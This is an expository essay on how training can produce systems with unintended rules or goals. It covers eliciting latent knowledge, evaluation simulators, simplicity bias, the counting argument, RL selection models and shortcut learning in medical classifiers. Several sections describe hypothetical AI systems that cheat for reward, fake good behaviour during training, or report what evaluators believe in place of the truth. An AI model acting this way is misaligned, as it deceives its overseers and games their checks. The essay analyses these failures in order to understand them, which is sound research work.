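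*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine although the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases, where people who watch the video can be confident of the answer.

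Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude from them. If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the actions would fool a person into thinking a missing diamond is safe, the direct translator reports that it is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

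Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. In their example, a system learns from an engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or incorrect. If the engineer is right about all the code in training, the system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

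By Theorem 5.2, if the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does on some other distribution, and training does not favor one capable system over another, then training may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system (one that gives the answer it treats as most probable). The theorem follows from Lemma 1, so it has the same limits.

It is debatable which of the two systems has the wrong goal. If the training objective is agreement with the engineer, the evaluation simulator still maximises it on the subtle bugs, and the honest system does not. Ngo classifies failures by how the original reward function would score the new behaviour, which makes the simulator's wrong answers an outer failure.

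### When the labels contain mistakes

When the labels contain mistakes, the evaluation simulator can fit them better than the honest system does. Suppose the training data includes a type of bug that the system can recognise but the engineer overlooks 80% of the time. If the system gets a point whenever it agrees with the engineer, it averages 0.8 points on such code by answering "correct" and 0.2 by answering "incorrect". A system that maximises its score will therefore call the code correct.

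Friedl and colleagues call such a mistake learnable, meaning that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the system can observe. They prove in Theorem 5.1, without any assumption about indifference, that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system must be an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer overlooks 5% of bugs for no discernible reason, the honest answer averages 0.95 points and is still the best one.

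With cross-entropy loss, a labelling mistake can affect what a network learns even when it isn't the most common label. Suppose labellers mark 20% of crossed sevens as 4s. A network that gives these images a probability of 0.99 for 7 and 0.01 for 4 has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.99 − 0.2 ln 0.01, or about 0.93, while a network that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.50. The second network's top answer is still 7, but its probabilities reflect the labellers' habits as well as the digits. This fits the view of Christiano and colleagues that any systematic error can give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator.

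Theorem 5.1 only covers systems with exactly optimal policies, which real networks usually lack. Christiano and colleagues argue that if training favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a sufficiently small number of errors. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, they think an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. The quick human reading of NIST's digits had 1.57% disagreement, far above that rate, though a careful labeller would presumably do better.

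Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to make label errors rarer or less harmful. Designers could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, train another AI to point out how a label might be wrong, or recheck the few examples that most affect the disputed answers. Christiano and colleagues consider label errors easier to solve than the tie between the two reporters. This seems right, because even perfect labels would not break the tie.

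### Buying labels where the rules disagree

Designers who can add to the dataset can, for example, collect the thin 3s that would separate A from B. By the counting argument, one more label rules out ten elevenths of the functions that fit but does nothing to settle the label of any other image. A label is much more useful when the list of candidate rules is short. If each new image splits the remaining candidates in half, ten labels can reduce a thousand candidates to one.

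Ben-David and colleagues analyse what happens when designers add some labelled target images and minimise a weighted average of the target and source errors, αε_T + (1 − α)ε_S. For any classifier, this average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ). In the thick-pen example, where D is 1 and λ is 0, an α of 0.9 makes the difference at most 0.05. But a high α puts most of the weight on the labelled target images, which may be few, so the best α depends on how many there are.

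Designers still have to find the images to which the rules give different labels. If they have no particular suspicion to test, they could train several networks and look for images that the networks classify differently. But if every network had learned to call an image a 3 only when its stroke was thick, they would all misclassify a thin 3 and the search would not find it.

To separate the correct answer from the labeller's answer, designers need cases that the labeller would get wrong, and they also need another way to find the right label. They could ask the person who wrote an unclear digit what it was, or run a program, which may reveal a bug that the engineer missed.

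Christiano and colleagues consider a similar approach for the vault. A person operates it, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will give the wrong answer, so a reporter that simulates the observer no longer fits the labels. But a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses, using only human knowledge, does fit them. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

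AI assistants could help people understand more of these attacks and label more of them correctly. Christiano and colleagues object that teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. A reporter that simulated the best-informed people the designers could produce would then still fit every label. They also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But such a model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which case people could not use it to label anything except the videos.

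These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so they have not shown that better labels would fail in practice. Each improvement in the labels still rules out simulators of less well-informed people. For the worst case, they conclude that designers need a way to make training favour the direct translator when a human simulator also fits the labels.

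This has also proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that a human simulator's answers would vary too little. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

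## Which of the fitting solutions training finds

Networks trained to classify digits do far better than chance on test images. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training labels would do no better than chance, so the inductive bias of the architecture and training method must favour some fitting solutions over others.

### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation is that networks can't represent the bad functions in the first place. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this is wrong. They took CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard image networks on the result without changing any other setting. One of these networks, a small version of a design called Inception, had about 1.65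 million weights:

| Labels on the training images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would score 10% on the test. The network had memorised the random labels, and this took only a little longer than learning the true ones. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

So the same network and training method can produce either a decent classifier or a lookup table, depending on the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak. The error-rate bound of about 63 that we saw earlier is an example.

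Designers often add regularisers, such as a penalty on large weights, to discourage overfitting. These help, but they don't explain much of a network's ability to generalise. When Zhang and colleagues turned off both the weight penalty and the random cropping of images, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also treats this result as evidence that good generalisation doesn't require regularisation.

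### A bias towards simple functions

A popular hypothesis is that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on a problem small enough to analyse in detail. Their functions take seven bits and return 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

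They gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity K by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed, so a function that always returns 0 has a very low K. The probability P(f) of getting a function f obeyed roughly

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, before any training at all, because many more settings of the weights produce them.

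This bias has to be strong to make simple functions more likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has a probability of around 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the bias is weaker, the network will most likely compute a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues could test this because, in one type of network, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the bias. They trained networks to fit half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them uniformly did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one, even though the weakly biased network still favoured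 the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

A bias towards simplicity is useful only if the world is simple in the same way. Because the experiment varied the bias itself, it is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success. Its main weakness is that it used seven-bit functions, which are very different from photographs.

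The analysis also gives a neat description of what labels do. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending with a function f that fits the training set S is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

and the probability of ending with a function that doesn't fit is zero. The labels eliminate functions, and the bias alone determines the odds among those that remain. Strictly, the formula describes drawing random weights until some setting fits. Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which gradient descent gave approximately the same odds.

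Something similar may hold in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and training makes the ones that earn high reward more likely. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. Agents in a small grid world developed in stages like these.

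### Simple for the network

The function that is simplest for a network may not be the one its designers intended. In the seven-bit experiments, the function the strongly biased network found most often was typically simpler than the target. In the thick-pen dataset, a network can estimate stroke width fairly well by adding up the ink in all 784 pixels, which takes much less computation than recognising the shape of a 3. A preference for simplicity would make training less likely to find solutions that memorise the dataset or rules that change in 2030, but it might well favour network B over network A.

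The bias can depend on details as trivial as units of measurement, so even "simple" isn't quite the right word for it. Suppose a model uses two numbers to score how likely an image is to be a 3. The first, x₁, is 1 if the image has the shape of a 3 and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 3 if the stroke is thick and 0 if it is thin. The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it should be 1 for a 3 and 0 for anything else. Every 3 in training is thick and every other digit is thin, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly.

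If both weights start at zero and training minimises squared error, gradient descent ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. These are the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues describe this tendency towards small weights in linear models. A thin 3 then scores 0.1, while a thick 8 scores 0.9. If the designers had recorded a thick stroke as 0.1 instead of 3, the same procedure would have given w₁ ≈ 0.99 and w₂ ≈ 0.10, and a thin 3 would score 0.99. The labels and the information in the inputs are the same in both cases, but the model relies more on whichever feature has the larger numbers.

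In real networks, prominent features seem to have an advantage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 environments outside the training distribution. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. Researchers have tested classifiers for the same preference using composite images that pair a simple cue with a complicated one.

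### Where gradient descent stops

So far the starting weights have mattered only on average. For a single training run they can decide the result, because gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. Each step is

θ ← θ − εG

where θ is the list of weights, G the list of slopes and ε the step size. Once every slope is zero the weights stop moving, whether or not a lower loss exists somewhere else.

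For a single weight w, the loss (w² − 1)² + 0.2w + 0.3 has two valleys, one near w = −1, where the loss is about 0.10, and one near w = 1, where it is about 0.50. With small steps, a training run that starts at w = 0.5 ends in the shallower valley, and one that starts at w = −0.5 ends in the deeper one. Both runs stop because the slope is close to zero at the bottom of each valley.

Gradient descent can settle on valley floors, and some valley floors are better than others. I don't think this makes small slopes its "true objective", with lower loss only a side effect. Gradient descent moves away from hilltops, where the slope is also zero. For example, a run that starts just to the right of the hilltop between the valleys begins with a slope close to zero, and the slope gets steeper before it flattens out.

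For large networks, the more relevant problem is probably that many settings have the same low loss, rather than that training gets stuck at a high one, since Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit even random labels. In the two-number model, if w₁ starts at 1 and w₂ at 0, the loss is already zero and training changes nothing, so the model keeps relying on shape. A designer who knew how to choose such a start for a real network would already have solved much of the problem.

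### The counting argument

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a well-known argument that training might produce a system with the wrong goal. A capable system could behave well in training because it has the intended goal, because it cares about a proxy for that goal, or because it wants something unrelated and expects good behaviour to help it get that later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system this last reason, so the goals compatible with good behaviour in training vastly outnumber the intended ones. If we have no reason to think that training favours the intended goals, we should expect it to find one of the others.

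Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks never generalise, since most functions that fit a training set do badly on new inputs. Mingard and colleagues' uniform learner did no better than chance, as this reasoning predicts, but trained networks with a suitable bias did much better on simple targets.

I think this objection defeats the version of the argument that treats every goal as equally likely. But it doesn't show that unintended goals are unlikely, and there are two decent replies to it.

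One proposal is that we should count settings of the weights instead of functions or goals. Mingard and colleagues argue that networks generalise because simple functions take up more of the weight space, so counting weight settings gives the right prediction about overfitting. To apply this to goals, we would need to work out which goals take up the most weight space, and nobody knows how to do that for a large network. But an example shows how sensitive the answer is to the odds we give each goal. Suppose one intended goal competes with 999 others. If all are equally likely, the intended goal has a 0.1% chance. If its description is ten bits shorter than each of the others', and each bit saved doubles the odds, its chance is 1,024/2,023, or about 51%. If a single rival's description is instead ten bits shorter than all the others', that rival has the 51% chance.

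The other reply is that success on a test set doesn't show that a network has learned the intended goal. Networks A and B both get perfect scores on test images from the thick-pen source. The overfitting example shows that training avoids solutions that fail on more data of the same sort, but a system with an unintended goal need not fail on such data. Critics of the counting argument can fairly respond that networks also often do well on somewhat different data, and B would not.

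The dispute is therefore about the premise that training has no particular tendency towards the intended goal among those that fit. This premise is close to the indifference condition that Friedl and colleagues needed for their lemma, and counting the goals that fit can't establish it. A weaker version of the argument still holds. There are many ways to get a wrong goal, so we shouldn't dismiss that possibility without a specific reason to expect the right one.

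### Models of selection during reinforcement learning

Some researchers have tried to replace this kind of argument with equations for how training changes the odds. A good place to start is a toy model from the research group Geodesic, in which a system picks among a few options, each with a probability πᵢ and a reward rᵢ. The probabilities come from adjustable numbers θᵢ, which the system exponentiates and divides by their sum, as a digit network does with its ten outputs. On average, each update is

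Δθᵢ ∝ πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the current average reward. An option gains more if it beats the average by more, and also if the system already chooses it more often.

The options can be motives as well as actions. Suppose a system at first fails its task 85% of the time, succeeds 10% of the time out of a wish to help, and succeeds 5% of the time out of a wish for high reward. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.15, and acting on either successful motive earns 0.85 more than that. The updates are proportional to 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 for the wish to help and 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 for the wish for reward. If training continues in small steps until only 1% of attempts fail, the wish to help accounts for about 95% of attempts and the wish for reward for about 4%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to more than 21:1, although both motives earned the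 same reward throughout.

If the starting shares were reversed, the wish for reward would end up with the larger share, by the same margin, and the success rate during training would be the same. The difference would appear only when the two motives lead to different actions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes the same point with another model, in which selection acts only on what an agent does, whatever objectives it was built with.

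A good start is less reliable when the rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, because the system can solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating is rare at first, the system learns to make honest attempts, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Real training also estimates the average update from a limited number of attempts, so a system that happens to cheat a few times early may learn to cheat much sooner. Geodesic says these toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

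### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a similar model to examine when training would produce reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeker reasons about what will earn high reward and acts accordingly. It might consider faking the results of some software tests, conclude that the grader would notice, and do the work properly. A reward-hacker might have no concept of reward.

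In the toy model, the expected reward in one training environment is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p is the probability that the system engages in reward-seeking on a given attempt, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it doesn't. The model calls b the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in that environment and may not help elsewhere. Training can raise R by increasing p, if a is larger than b, or by improving either skill.

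Let p = 0.01, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and suppose that p and b each depend on one adjustable number through an S-shaped curve. The push towards reward-seeking is then p(1 − p)(a − b), or about 0.003, and the push to improve the local skill is (1 − p)b(1 − b), or about 0.25. The local skill improves more than 80 times as fast, so it will soon catch up, and reward-seeking will lose its advantage before it becomes common.

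Now suppose the system trains in N such environments at once. If reward-seeking carries over completely from each environment to all the others, and local skills don't carry over at all, the push towards reward-seeking is N times as large and the push on each local skill is unchanged. With a held at 0.8 for simplicity, solving the equations shows that reward-seeking makes up more than half of all attempts before the local skills catch up if N is at least 124. If p starts at 0.001 instead, N has to be at least about 1,200. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off in its simulations, where a rarer habit needs more varied training to become dominant. The boundary is roughly a straight line when the habit's initial frequency and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

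This depends heavily on what carries over. Arithmetic is also useful in many environments, as one reader of the post pointed out, but it isn't reward-seeking. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, which the post acknowledges is probably unrealistic. A system can also earn high reward without representing reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation in training.

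*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims about those pressures instead of arguing qualitatively. The paper checks the framework on several reinforcement learning setups.

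Evidence is mixed on whether reward-seeking grows during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run sided with their grader more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

### Whether competence generalises further than intended goals

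A system that is competent in training will often be fairly competent elsewhere. Alignment researchers disagree about whether intended goals carry over as well.

Those who expect competence to generalise further than good goals have a strong argument from error correction. If a capable agent running a sorting office misreads thin 3s, letters come back, and if it wants letters to arrive, it has both evidence of the mistake and a reason to fix it. If the agent instead reads perfectly but has come to want thick ink on envelopes, returned letters don't show it that this goal is a mistake, and it has no reason to regard it as one. False beliefs hinder an agent whatever its goal, but only people oppose goals that people don't like. A related argument is that almost any demanding task, even a badly designed one, rewards competence, while training rewards good goals only if its designers have set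 it up to do so.

I find this a convincing explanation of why small errors in goals would persist. It explains less about how large the errors are to begin with. It also applies only to agents that can learn from the results of their actions, unlike a fixed digit classifier, which can't correct its reading of digits either.

I think the best counterargument is that good behaviour may also be a general trait that training can find easily. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning starts, so honest and helpful patterns may already be common. In Geodesic's model, that early advantage grows. Geodesic also suggests that a motive to fake good behaviour could become less common even if it is more common at first, because a system that is faking will sometimes defect and so earn less reward than one that is sincere. This effect would not occur if the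 faking system never defected in training.

Some experimental evidence supports the optimistic view. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to train traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, in areas including health, law and engineering. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to replicate this with open models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved the same traits in areas it hadn't covered, raised scores on other alignment tests, and made the model more robust to prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. The results were much weaker on other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

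## Experiments with image classifiers that learned the wrong rule

Researchers have built real datasets similar to the imaginary thick-pen one. They add a second feature that correlates with the label during training, break that correlation at test time, and measure how far accuracy falls. A feature that a classifier uses instead of the one its designers intended is called a shortcut.

### Red and green digits

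Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of MNIST called Colored MNIST. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They first gave each image the correct label, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a perfect digit reader agrees with the final labels only 75% of the time. Finally they coloured each digit red or green, so that in training most digits labelled "high" were red. They made two training sets and a test set, which differ in how often the colour matches the label:

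| Images | Colour matches the label | Shape matches the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First training set | 80% | 75% |
| Second training set | 90% | 75% |
| Test set | 10% | 75% |

Ordinary training on both training sets produced a network that classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images, where random guessing would score 50%. The network had learned to classify mainly by colour, and the test set reversed the link between colour and label. A network trained only on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test, which shows that shape was not too hard to learn.

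Because some labels were flipped, shape matches the label only 75% of the time in the two training sets together, while colour matches it about 85% of the time. A network that uses colour therefore has a lower loss than one that uses shape, whereas networks A and B in the thick-pen example had equal losses. Colored MNIST shows that a network will learn to use an unintended feature that predicts the labels better than the intended one, which is less surprising than learning to use it when both features predict the labels equally well.

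### A rule that is best in every environment

Ordinary training pools the two sets, which loses the information that colour was more reliable in one than in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST discarded the same kind of information when they mixed the two groups of writers. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues propose, treats each set as a separate environment. It searches for a way to represent the images so that, given that representation, the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment.

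Colour alone predicts a digit's label correctly 80% of the time in the first training set and 90% of the time in the second. Shape alone predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. Only shape passes the test, because the right level of confidence in its predictions is the same in both sets.

The exact method is very hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an approximation. It minimises

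Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + μ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where f is the network's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and μ sets how much the second term counts. The slope shows whether multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the network is overconfident or underconfident there and pays a penalty.

This excludes colour. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, a rule that outputs c for red and −c for green has a slope of c(c − 0.6) in the first training set and c(c − 0.8) in the second. Both slopes are zero only if c is 0, in which case the rule makes no prediction. The equivalent rule for shape has a slope of c(c − 0.5) in both sets, so it avoids the penalty at c = 0.5.

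On Colored MNIST, the network trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, where the highest expected score for a rule that ignores colour is 75%. Its test score was much higher than the 17.1% from standard training, but lower than that of the network trained on greyscale images.

The method requires knowing which environment each image came from. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classifiers, also stresses that it works only if the unwanted correlation varies between environments while the wanted one stays the same. In the thick-pen dataset, every 3 is thick whoever wrote it, so splitting the images by writer would still let network B pass the test as easily as network A.

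Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if a network's total training loss is small, the IRM penalty must be small too, whatever features the network uses. A network large enough to fit almost every training image can therefore rely on colour and incur almost no penalty. They propose a modified penalty that simulates more varied environments, and report that it consistently outperformed other versions of IRM.

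### Who chose the settings

Any training method has settings that someone must choose, such as the step size or, for IRM, the weight μ. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily, but for IRM they tried random settings and kept the network that did best in a comparison that included the test set.

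This turned out to make a huge difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, repeated the experiment with three ways of choosing the settings. Accuracy on the reversed colours was:

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
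| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

Colour predicts the labels better than shape in the training environments, so a designer who picks the network with the best score there will pick one that uses colour. Invariant risk minimisation can produce a network that uses shape, but the designer needs some images in which the relationship between colour and label is reversed to identify that network. A designer who had those images would already know that colour was unreliable.

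Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ordinary training with eight methods for handling new environments, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks. No matter how they chose the settings, no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. They concluded that large gains were hard to get on these datasets, not that such methods can't work. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a similar result on a different version of coloured MNIST. IRM, run with its original code, showed no advantage over ordinary training, while a greyscale network worked perfectly.

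Kamath and colleagues found that the approximation can also fail in a simpler way. They replaced each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the solutions exactly. Shape matched the label 90% of the time, and colour matched it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test data, colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Loss in the two training environments | Loss with colours reversed |
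| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM, which uses only shape | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Approximate IRM, with a very large penalty weight | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Classifiers trained with the approximate method relied on colour more than those trained in the ordinary way. The method's penalty tests only whether scaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss, so a rule can pass even if it is a little overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. Adding more training environments of the same kind would not fix this.

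The failure is milder than it may look in the table, because all three rules give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRM and ordinary training did about equally badly.

### Digits joined to photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that matches the thick-pen example more closely. Each image joined an MNIST digit to a photograph from CIFAR10. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck. The labels were all correct, and either half of an image was enough to determine its label.

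Researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 images, each combining a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, where both halves indicated the label. All four networks reached 100% accuracy. To test which half the networks used, the researchers randomly swapped halves between images. Swapping the photographs didn't affect the outputs, but swapping the digits made the outputs unrelated to the labels. The networks had ignored the photographs completely, although one of the four designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

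Nobody had a use for the classifier, so neither half was the right one to rely on. But if the designers had wanted a vehicle detector, they would have got a digit reader with a perfect test score. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with all ten digits, each joined to its own category of photograph, and the network again relied mainly on the digit.

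The digits were slightly better evidence than the photographs (100% versus 95.4%), but Shah and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation with an artificial dataset in which the simple feature was less reliable. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number separated the two classes with a single cut-off, but was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule that used it alone could be right only 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers separated the classes perfectly, but in seven alternating bands, so a rule that used one of them needed six cut-offs.

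When the researchers removed the first number, their networks learned the bands and scored 100% on the test. When they left it in, the networks used only the first number and scored about 94% to 95%, though they still fitted between 98% and almost 100% of the training examples, presumably by memorising many of the uninformative ones. Networks could therefore reach a low training loss with either rule, and those given the first number missed the rule that works better even on new data from the same source.

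Training several networks independently and combining their answers didn't solve the problem, because the combination still depended only on the simplest feature. Comparing the networks with each other would therefore not have exposed the shortcut.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found that such models can behave quite differently under stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. A designer who trains one model and checks its test score has picked one of these models more or less at random.

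### Hospital images

The shortcuts in these datasets were deliberate, but medical images contain unplanned ones, some of which come from the hospital rather than the patient.

Training can pick these up because they help reduce the loss. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 5% at the other. A network that gives every image the overall rate of 17.5% has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.46. If it can recognise the hospital, perhaps from a label in the corner, and gives each image that hospital's rate, its loss falls to about 0.40, even though it has learned nothing about lungs.

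*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks trained to detect pneumonia perform at new hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites the study as evidence that performance can get worse depending on the hospital. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks for detecting COVID-19 can rely on text markers and on artefacts at the borders of X-rays, as *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* recounts.

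Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can do well by looking for drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a test of one network on images with and without drains. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Guessing would give 0.5. A hospital would most want help with the images without drains, since a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

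This gap is good evidence of a shortcut but not proof, because patients with drains may also differ in how visible their illness is. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* similarly warns that the scanner or hospital can correlate with the severity of disease as well as with irrelevant marks. It adds that identifying the hospital from a network's internal features doesn't show that the network uses that information to make a diagnosis.

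Experiments that change the image itself give stronger evidence. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real chest X-rays, and its results suggest that current networks that diagnose several conditions at once may use shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and found that networks could use parts that should have been irrelevant. The networks' scores on chest X-rays showed this clearly, but their scores for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of a shortcut.

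Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many medical classifiers depend on shortcuts. Researchers have found examples in X-rays, mammograms, eye photographs and brain scans, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). The shortcuts include surgical pen marks on skin and the make of an MRI scanner. Some are invisible to people, which makes them much harder to look for. In earlier work by the same group, networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans used the patient's sex and race.

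Newer networks have the same problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four large collections of chest X-rays in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of dataset. The comparison attributed this mainly to the data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an "essential open problem" in the field.

A network that looks for drains could harm untreated patients by failing to flag them. But like network B, it only classifies images, so these experiments are evidence about which rules networks learn, not about goals.

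### Removing a shortcut that someone has noticed

Designers can often counteract a shortcut once they know about it. In the simplest case, the greyscale network on Colored MNIST outperformed IRM because its designers knew that colour was irrelevant and removed it.

A common version of this is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, for example with random colours or different crops. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of it as removing features. If a digit's colour is random in every copy, colour no longer predicts the label. In the thick-pen case, the designers could thicken and thin the strokes by computer, but they would first have to suspect stroke width and be sure that it carries no information they want.

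*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reviews a study that used tissue samples each scanned on several scanners, so that images of the same sample differed only in the scanner used. Training a model to represent these images alike raised its AUC for predicting a genetic mutation only from 0.738 to 0.768, but cut the variation in its predictions across scanners from 0.389 to 0.121. The method requires scanning the same samples more than once.

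In another study in the review, researchers tried to remove information about the hospital from the features of a model for tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The method required knowing which hospital each image came from.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* proposes leaving the learned features unchanged and correcting the network's probabilities separately for images with and without a chest drain. The paper reports that this beat all the methods it was compared with by a large margin. But it requires someone to know that drains are the problem and to be able to tell which images contain one.

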